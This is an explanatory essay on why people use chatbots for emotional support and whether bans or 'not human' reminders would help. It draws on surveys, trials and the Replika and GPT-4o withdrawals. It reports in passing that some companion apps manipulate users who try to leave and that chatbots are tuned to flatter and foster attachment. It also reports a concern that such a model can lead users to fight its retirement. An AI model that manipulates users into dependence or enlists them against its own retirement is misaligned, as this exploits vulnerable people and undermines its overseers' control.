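# Why Banning or Warning Against Emotional Use of Chatbots May Fail, and What Could Meet the Needs Behind It

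## Why people turn to chatbots for emotional support

Emotional use of a chatbot means talking to it for comfort, company, intimacy or help with one's mental health. Modern chatbots run on large language models, which produce fluent replies to almost anything a person types or says, and they have become common since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some people who use them to draft letters and understand tax forms also tell them about a divorce, a panic attack or an empty weekend.

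Governments and companies have begun to discourage emotional use of chatbots through restrictions and reminders. Restrictions forbid, block or limit this use, for example through age bans, time limits or the removal of a feature. Reminders are notices during a conversation that the user is talking to a machine. How well these measures can work depends a good deal on why people turn to chatbots, and researchers disagree about that.

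People may turn to two kinds of chatbot for emotional support. Companies design or market companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites an app-store listing that offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are made for many tasks, and users may or may not talk to them about their feelings.

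Most emotional use seems to happen on general-purpose chatbots. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, three quarters named a general-purpose model as their AI companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated companion app. A law that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of these conversations.

### How many people do it

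The lowest recent figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that one in ten, and one in five of those under 30, ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. A Pew chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 4% of adults use them for companionship. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

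British figures are much higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of people who use large language models at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support. The trade publication Open Minds reported in *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* that the share was 53.6% in a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University.

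Most of the spread probably comes from how the researchers counted, since Americans are unlikely to differ that much from the British, let alone from other Americans.

Pew's percentages include people who don't use chatbots. The 10% of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support make up about 20% of the 49% who use chatbots at all. The same calculation gives 19% for teenagers, 64% of whom use chatbots, and 30% for adults under 30. Adults under 30 are therefore more likely to use chatbots, and those who do are also more likely than adult users overall to seek emotional support from them.

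The samples differ too. Enock and Margetts recruited 2,002 people through an online panel and matched them to the UK population by age, gender and region, yet 92.7% of them had tried a large language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll for the BBC. AISI's 33% comes from the entry questionnaire of a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Participants had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, so they may well be warmer towards AI than the general population, even if the sample matches the census.

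The surveys also worded their questions differently. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", while Kirk and colleagues asked about companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Enock and Margetts gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal support, which might cover a question about a mortgage. The George Mason question concerned stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, so someone who once asked for a breathing exercise before a job interview could honestly answer yes.

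Wording also largely explains why one figure for teenagers is so high. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had used AI "companions" at least once. Only 33% had used them for social purposes, which included conversation practice, role-play, friendship and romance as well as emotional support. Pew's 12% covers only support and advice.

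In the AISI sample, 33% had used a chatbot for emotional support over a year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Overall, roughly a fifth to a third of chatbot users in the two countries have turned to one for emotional support, most of them only occasionally.

But even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people, the figure reported by the technology newsletter Platformer. The company worries about exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to what researchers call emotional dependence, which is reliance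 on a chatbot for comfort that a person finds hard to control and that harms other parts of life.

OpenAI cautions that when a behaviour is this rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary users, that error alone would add 800,000 people to the count. The software will also miss some people who are in real trouble, which lowers the count. The 1.2 million figure is therefore reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

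### The reasons users give

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions to see why people confide in language models. Posters repeatedly said that chatbots are always available, anonymous and nonjudgmental, and that talking to one burdens nobody. The researchers acknowledge that people who post about their chatbots on Reddit are not typical users. Each of these qualities is the opposite of something that makes it hard to ask a person for support.

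Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people tend to become distressed when others are out of reach, such as late at night, during work hours, or right after an argument with the person they would normally call. Even when a friend is available, people hold back for fear of embarrassment, judgement, or wearing out the friendship.

Some people also turn to chatbots because they can't afford a therapist or may have to wait months for an appointment. A chatbot is free or cheap and answers immediately. For them, the realistic alternative may be no support at all.

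Loneliness is the reason that gets the most attention. It means the distress of having less or poorer social contact than one wants, which is different from being alone; plenty of people live alone contentedly, and plenty of married people are lonely. The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that about one person in six worldwide is lonely, with the highest rates among teenagers. Its data run from 2014 to 2023, so chatbots of the present kind cannot have caused much of it. (Whether they relieve it is a separate matter; in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% of Americans reported no change either way.)

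But loneliness cannot be the whole explanation. The WHO estimates that about 11% of people in high-income countries are lonely, while three times that share of the AISI sample had used AI for emotional purposes within a year. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but even if every lonely person in Britain confided in a chatbot, many people who are not lonely would have to be doing so too. Shi and colleagues describe the same pattern in the United States, where lonely people are overrepresented among emotional users but people across the population use chatbots this way.

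In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report that 39% chose "hurt" and 19% "help". Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 49% choosing "hurt" and 23% "help", even though they use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group. The question was about people in general, and respondents may make an exception for themselves, but the result is still puzzling. Young people may see chatbots as second best, to be used when what they would prefer isn't available, or they may distrust the habit and keep it anyway. These two explanations lead to very different views about restriction.

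### The case against prohibition

An older theory about internet use supports the "second best" reading. In 2014 the psychologist Daniel Kardefelt-Winther criticised researchers for treating heavy internet use as an addiction in its own right without asking why people were online. Someone who lacks company in daily life may play an online game for the other players, and someone under stress may play to stop thinking about it. Kardefelt-Winther called this compensatory internet use, meaning the use of a technology to make up for something missing elsewhere in life. It can give the person some company, but it can also cause new problems if the game crowds out everything else.

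Applied to chatbots, the theory yields an argument against prohibition that runs as follows.

1. An unmet need, such as a lack of company or of affordable care, drives much emotional use.
2. A restriction takes away the product and leaves the need where it was.
3. The person then does one of three things: switches to another chatbot or service, goes without, or finds human help.
4. Only finding human help is clearly better than the starting point, and the restriction does nothing to make human help easier to find.

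In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) harshly criticize chatbot companies and call for the removal of human-like design features, but they also insist on tackling the mental health crisis that "causes and reinforces harmful reliance on AI". The concern that restrictions lead people to switch services is familiar from the debate over social media. When Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, warned that many children would find workarounds or move to less regulated platforms, and that social media was a lifeline for isolated children.

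The claim that a ban leaves the need in place is almost true by definition, at least for needs that existed before the product, but the argument is too hasty about what happens next. People who go without a chatbot lose something if it was doing them good. If it was harming them, for instance by encouraging a delusion or taking up the hours in which they used to see friends, they are better off without it, and the need that remains is no worse than before. People who switch to another product may get better safeguards or none. Judging the effect of a ban therefore requires data on how many people go without, how many switch and to what, and how harmful the original product was to each of them.

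The argument also applies only to people who already have the habit and then lose the product. It leaves out people who never start because the product isn't available. If a restriction keeps a fifteen-year-old with a reasonable set of friends from drifting into nightly conversations with a chatbot boyfriend, she has no habit to move to another product. The number of such people depends on whether the argument's opening premise is true, and a good deal of recent research suggests that it is only partly true.

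### Products that create their own demand

Newsday interviewed a woman who was not looking for a confidant when she heard an owl late one night and asked a chatbot whether the birds might be mating. The answer impressed her. A couple of years later, she was recording her dreams with AI and sometimes asking it for help analysing them.

Shi and colleagues think that emotional support from chatbots mostly begins as a by-product of some other task. A worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor mentions how frightened she is. The reply is kind and better than expected, so the next time the person is upset, they are a little more likely to think of the chatbot before a friend. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, a term from decision research for how earlier choices influence later ones.

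Their main evidence is a study that researchers ran with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned non-personal topics, and the rest could discuss whatever they liked. At the start and end, all of them said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal-topics group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed in the non-personal group.

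The result is striking because participants used the chatbot for only five minutes a day and nobody had set it up as a companion. But the study supports only half of the account. The researchers told the first group to get personal, so the study shows what happens once people confide in a chatbot, not how often they start doing so by accident. For that, Shi and colleagues rely on an analysis of posts in a Reddit community about AI companions, many of whose members had not set out to find one. They also concede that stating a preference is not the same as actually calling a friend less often.

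The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that design matters, because they varied the design. They took an openly available model and added a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity that let them raise or lower a single trait, in this case relationship-seeking. At high settings the model joked, simulated emotion and showed an interest in the person, while at low settings it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one of five settings. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics.

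In the first session, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, after a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Talking about personal matters rather than politics raised that interest by 7.5 points, regardless of how warm the chatbot was. A single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later, so the increase seems to come from repeated use. Using the warm versions for a month brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health compared with using the cold ones.

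Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with the early stages of dependence. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version was combined with personal topics, as in most real companionship, there was one extra person for every 11.

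Because the settings were assigned at random, differences in need between participants cannot explain these results. This is evidence that demand does not come entirely from the user's side. However, the effects are modest and concern intentions reported on a questionnaire. Also, because the trial compared warm AI with cold AI, it does not show how many participants would ever have sought company from a machine.

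Companies have reasons to make chatbots encourage emotional attachment. Shi and colleagues note that firms commonly measure success in time spent, messages sent and return visits, and a chatbot that flatters and remembers does well on all of them. Some companion apps also use manipulative tactics on users who try to leave. Olof-Ors and Smit add that people who feel they are in a relationship hand over more, and more accurate, personal data, which gives companies a motive beyond subscriptions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) covers an update that OpenAI described as warmer and more emotionally aware. OpenAI released the update the month after publishing its estimate of how many users were already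 attached. Several researchers have proposed designs that would counter this trend.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts can be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Someone may first use a chatbot to write a work email, then keep talking to it because they have nobody else to talk to. But which cause is stronger matters for policy. If unmet need creates most of the demand, restrictions will mostly send people elsewhere until human company and care become easier to get. If the products create most of it, design rules could reduce the demand itself, and keeping people from starting would be more useful than opponents of prohibition allow.

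Much of the evidence people cite on whether chatbots meet an existing need or create one fits both views equally well. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among the people who used ChatGPT most. Unhappy people may use it more, or heavy use may make people unhappy. When AISI tracked the main Reddit forum for Character.AI during an outage, posting jumped to more than 30 times its normal rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness and lost sleep. They may have lost their only source of comfort, or they may have had a habit that the product created.

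Researchers could get better evidence by measuring loneliness, friendships and access to care before people first use a chatbot, then tracking who comes to use it for emotional support. If those people were already worse off than people who use chatbots only for practical tasks, that would suggest that unmet needs lead to emotional use. If the two groups start out alike and diverge later, the chatbot would seem to be the cause. A trial could also give some emotional users easy access to human company or a therapist without restricting their chatbot use. If their emotional use then fell sharply, that would strongly support the idea that they had been compensating for a lack of human support. If they carried on as before and didn't use the human help, the argument against prohibition would be much weaker.

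The remaining test is what happens when people lose a companion chatbot. Both accounts predict grief and a rush to other chatbots in the first days, so people's behavior some months later is better evidence. A craving created by the product should fade by then, especially in people with friends to go back to, whereas a need that existed beforehand should persist, and people should still be looking for something to meet it. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve taking a cherished companion away from thousands of people to test this, but companies have done so for other reasons.

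## Replika and GPT-4o: adults who lost a companion

The two best-documented cases mostly involve adults. In February 2023 the company behind Replika blocked its chatbots from erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users had come to treat as a friend or partner. Both companies reversed these changes within weeks, at least for paying or long-standing customers, but OpenAI retired the model for good six months later.

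### Replika's update of February 2023

About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with it. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and cited reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

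The order applied only to Italy, but Luka changed the app everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users, including adults, without warning. A chatbot that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know the reason for the change or whether it would last. Many wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

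On 24 March, Luka let users return to the old version, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The Italian case went on until 2025, when the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no real age check at the time of the 2023 order. The decision was about privacy and children, and did not address whether an adult should be free to have a chatbot as a partner.

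### A companion that no longer seems the same

De Freitas and colleagues wanted to know whether users had lost more than a favourite product. They first asked 101 Replika users, recruited on Reddit, to rate their relationships with various people, brands and apps. Replika scored higher than a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika. These users also felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, so they may have been more reclusive than most people.

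Another 120 users imagined losing their Replika, a pet and several favourite products. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn each loss, the pet averaged 75, Replika 64, a favourite game character 55 and a favourite brand 47. But they expected to be about as disappointed or frustrated at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app or car.

To study the update, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotions in them. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. There was no such shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates can explain it.

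Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Much of the reaction was therefore anger from customers who had lost something they paid for, although someone who wants a refund can also want their partner back. The software also mislabelled some posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found that 65 of them explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

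The negative mood lasted at least until the end of February, nearly a month after it began. The study's data stop there, so they cannot show when the mood lifted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, repeats the figure of nearly a month.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity," the impression that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on experiments, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people judge whether someone who has changed is still the same person. People base these judgments more on moral character and personality than on memory. On this account, a Replika that kept its name and appearance but rejected its user had in effect been replaced. Relatives of people with some forms of dementia can have a similar experience when someone with a familiar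 face and voice begins to act like a stranger.

To test the idea, the researchers ran a randomised experiment with 320 users of companion apps, most of whom saw their companion as a friend. Some imagined an update that changed nothing, and others imagined that the companion turned cold after an update and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, but the second figure fell to 39 if people could go back to the old version. Those who thought the companion had lost its identity expected to mourn more, and this perceived loss statistically accounted for much of the update's effect on expected mourning.

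Another experiment, with 302 users, described updates that made the companion more capable. In one version, it could talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this was a technical improvement, but the mourning they expected to feel averaged 40 points, compared with 14 when nothing had changed.

These experiments show that a change in the relationship causes people to expect grief. They don't show how much grief would follow, and people tend to overestimate how badly a future loss will affect them. De Freitas and colleagues came closer to measuring actual grief with a survey soon after the real update. Users who thought their Replika's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health, but the survey ran while the forums were at their angriest. Still, if the explanation is right, a rule that leaves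 a companion chatbot running but removes its warmth could hurt existing users nearly as much as one that shuts it down. The group has since studied the launch of GPT-5 as a second natural experiment, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to the older model. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints within days and brought GPT-4o back as an optional "legacy" model for paying customers only.

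In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February. An older version from November 2024 remained available to software developers, so a determined user could still reach something similar.

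OpenAI said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage was low partly because free users could no longer select the model. It is also a poor guide to the situation in August 2025, when GPT-4o had been the default for everyone, and it doesn't measure how many users were emotionally attached to the model.

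Two studies analysed what the protesters wrote. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called GPT-4o a safe haven. Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow.

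Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. About 31% praised its style and the quality of its answers, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, to sort the posts.)

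Lai also tested whether the sense of being forced made the protest stronger. Posts that described the change as coercive were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment. But the share expressing grief or attachment stayed roughly level, at 13.6%, 17.1% and 12.9% from the least to the most coercive language, as The Decoder reports in *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Few posts used the strongest language, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, giving people a say might calm the political anger but do much less for the grief.

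For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Members said their companions had made them less lonely, were always available and had improved their mental health. Few reported harm, though some admitted to emotional dependence, and grief after model updates was common enough to form its own theme. Top-ranked posts in a supportive forum are likely to be favourable. The benefits are also self-reported, and nobody measured members' loneliness before they had companions.

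### What people did afterwards

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence on distress. The researchers compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19. The seven million posts and comments they collected run from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for moods unrelated to the companions.

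After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 12%, but the margin of error includes no change. When the company had removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or the ability to be intimate, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after lesser changes, and the odds of expressing loneliness rose 35% more. The classifiers detect language and don't diagnose anyone. The researchers also mostly picked cases that had already caused an outcry, so changes that drew less protest might do less damage.

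Some of the distress faded quickly. Expressions of anxiety, depression and stress declined faster from day to day after the more disruptive changes than after the milder ones. Do and colleagues suggest that people may have adapted, stopped using the service, moved to another one or tried to rebuild the old relationship. They could not tell from their data which of these happened, and the argument over prohibition depends on the answer.

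There is some evidence that people tried to recreate the companions they lost. The communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that gave about a week's notice before permanently shutting down. Many described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar responses to model updates, with people writing instructions to bring back the old behaviour or moving the companion to a rival service.

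Others felt that moving was impossible. A few #keep4o protesters considered Google's Gemini, but many saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. The share of users who switched could be higher, because people who were happy with a competitor had little reason to post under #keep4o.

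The same problem affects nearly everything known about these cases. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 61,846 came from 6,270, an average of almost ten each. If 800,000 people were still using GPT-4o at the end, Wu's protesters would be less than 1% of them. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, when the app had about 2.5 million active users. The people who posted were probably among the most attached and upset, and they were writing for an audience that included the company. Lai points out that people may exaggerate their grief in public for effect. The posts could also leave out some of the worst cases, since someone in real despair may not post at all.

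Forum data are especially bad at showing whether users turned to other people. Someone who lost a Replika, called an old friend and felt better would have stopped posting. None of these studies counts how many users did that, how many switched or how many went without. They also don't follow the same people for months, which would be necessary to learn whether the need outlasted the product. The #keep4o hashtag was still active in March 2026, but that was only six weeks after the final retirement, and people may keep campaigning after the feelings that prompted them have faded.

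### How far the cases resemble a ban

Even with better data, Replika and GPT-4o would be imperfect tests of prohibition. Luka removed one kind of intimacy but kept selling companionship. OpenAI replaced one model with another, and users could still tell ChatGPT about a divorce. Users who stayed hadn't necessarily overcome a need or learned to live with it, because the product still met part of it. OpenAI did list a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Switching models during emotional conversations was closer to a restriction than retiring GPT-4o was, but users could continue the conversation with the substitute.

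The differences don't all point the same way. A law that covered every chatbot would leave fewer places to go, so it could cause more distress and less switching. It could also come with months of notice, whereas Luka gave none. And both companies reversed course quickly, which may have taught users that a loud protest works and also ended the experiment before anyone could see how people managed without the product. (Character.AI's ban on under-18s is a closer parallel, but it concerns teenagers.)

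The cases are better evidence about the harm of taking a companion away. At least some users were distressed, and more so when the company offered them no help with the change. Do and colleagues found that the odds of expressing loneliness rose 49% more without such help, which is one reason researchers have begun to design gentler ways to withdraw a companion.

### Does the distress show a dependence?

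A defender of restrictions could argue from the same evidence that people who are devastated when a company updates its software were too dependent on it, and that policy should keep others from becoming that dependent. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes further and treats the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement.

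Grief alone cannot establish this. People in De Freitas and colleagues' survey expected to mourn a pet more than a Replika, and people do not treat grief for a pet as a reason to keep someone from having one. A post about heartbreak also does not show that the writer's use is out of control or harmful. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on altered or lost companions, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on them as a clinical disorder.

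Whether users accept a substitute can help distinguish grief from craving. Someone who craves comfort from a machine should accept any chatbot that provides it, while someone who is grieving wants a particular companion back. The many users who refused to switch to GPT-5 seem to be grieving, but they also found it cold, so a person hooked on GPT-4o's warmth and flattery would have rejected it too. A fairer test would offer them an equally warm chatbot with a different personality and see whether they liked it.

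Better evidence of dependence comes from outside these two cases. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots led some people to want the AI more while liking it less. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that people's Reddit posts showed more signs of distress after they took up AI companions, even though users they interviewed described feeling validated and practising social skills (*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, HIIT, 2026). One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, said "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us." Some of the people who protested were probably dependent, but nobody can say what share.

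The case for prevention doesn't really depend on that number, though. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that two features could make even a pleasant attachment risky: the relationship has no natural end, and the company can discontinue the product at any time. Of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues compiled, 11 had commercial or organisational causes, such as a failed funding round. Someone attached to a chatbot can therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to how well the relationship is going. Not starting avoids that risk, but it also means going without whatever comfort the chatbot would have given.

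But this is an argument for keeping new users from becoming attached. For someone who already has a companion, a sudden restriction causes the loss the policy is meant to prevent. Under Luka's compromise of March 2023, existing users could have their old partners back, but newcomers never got the feature. Data on how the newcomers fared, and whether they looked for the feature elsewhere, would be better evidence about prevention than posts from grieving users.

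## Reminders that a chatbot is not human

A reminder lets people keep the companion chatbots they already have and, if effective, could prevent newcomers from becoming attached. It is also inexpensive to provide. Laws requiring reminders have spread quickly since New York's took effect on 5 November 2025.

### What the laws require

New York's law applies to AI companions, meaning systems that simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance (*New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). Whether the law covers ChatGPT is therefore debatable, even though most people who use AI socially seem to use general-purpose chatbots.

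New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice when an interaction starts, although one such notice a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, in any wording. Companies also need a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a state suicide prevention fund, so the law raises money for prevention only when a company breaks it.

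California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers more products but requires fewer reminders. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), companies must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, at least every three hours, repeat the disclosure and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

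An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) that the enacted law does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so cautious companies may show the notice to all users anyway.

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all requiring some form of disclosure. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply and that the other nine take effect in 2027. Some require a notice only at the outset. Washington's law also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to any user that they are human. New York and California went further for minors in 2026.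 The European Union has had a general requirement since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

In the study that researchers ran with OpenAI, talking to a chatbot for five minutes a day was enough to shift people's preferences. Someone who talks to one that briefly would see New York's daily notice but never the one shown every three hours. An adult in California who knows that Replika is software might never see a notice.

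### How reminders are supposed to work

The theory is that people respond to a chatbot that jokes, remembers and sympathises much as they would to a person, and during a long conversation they may forget that it is not one. A reminder is meant to make them take the chatbot's affection less seriously, so that they are less likely to become dependent on it.

But someone can know that a chatbot is software and still believe that it cares about them. A participant in a workshop described in Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* thought people were especially likely to believe that an AI persona "actually feels and cares for them specifically." New York's notice does not contradict that belief. A separate bill, quoted in Plainstamp's compliance guide *New York AI Companion Models*, would have gone further by saying that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion." The enacted law does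 not contain this phrase, though some commentators have written as if it does.

### The critics' four objections

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that the theory is probably wrong. The paper offers no new data, and some of its claims have much better support than others.

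One argument against reminders is that emotional users already know they are talking to a machine, and the evidence for this is good. In interviews and posts, people with AI companions rarely sound confused about what the companion is. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) described deep attachments while denying that their chatbots had human qualities such as sentience. Some people do mistake a chatbot for a human, and some of them are in serious trouble, but they are exceptions.

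Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also say that knowing a chatbot is not human does not prevent attachment. The grief of Replika users fits that claim, as does a case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). One user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite recognising that it was not human.

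Accounts like this come from people who became attached, so they cannot show how many others stayed detached because they knew they were talking to a machine. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence, because all its participants had signed up to talk to an AI and the chatbot's warmth still affected how much they wanted AI companionship. But an on-screen reminder during a conversation may affect people more than already knowing that the chatbot is an AI, and the trial did not test this.

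The third objection is that a reminder could make dependence worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that people confide in chatbots "precisely because they know it isn't human" and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage users to reveal more and, because confiding makes people feel closer, to become more attached.

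There is some evidence for each step of this argument. Reddit users often say they confide in chatbots because they feel free from judgement. Scientific American reports that this also appealed to several of the Replika users whose posts Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied in *Too human and not human enough*. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites experiments in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to reveal things about themselves, though it adds that distrust of machines may outweigh this in health care. But *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* mentions an earlier study in which people told a human more than they told a robot. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, the link between confiding and closeness is well established between people, but findings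 for machines are mixed.

It is an inference that a *reminder* would set off this sequence, and it fits poorly with the claim that users already know the chatbot is not human. If the notice tells them nothing new, it is unclear why they would feel safer confiding after seeing it. The notice might have this effect by drawing their attention to the fact, but that could equally lead them to discount the chatbot's sympathy, as lawmakers hope.

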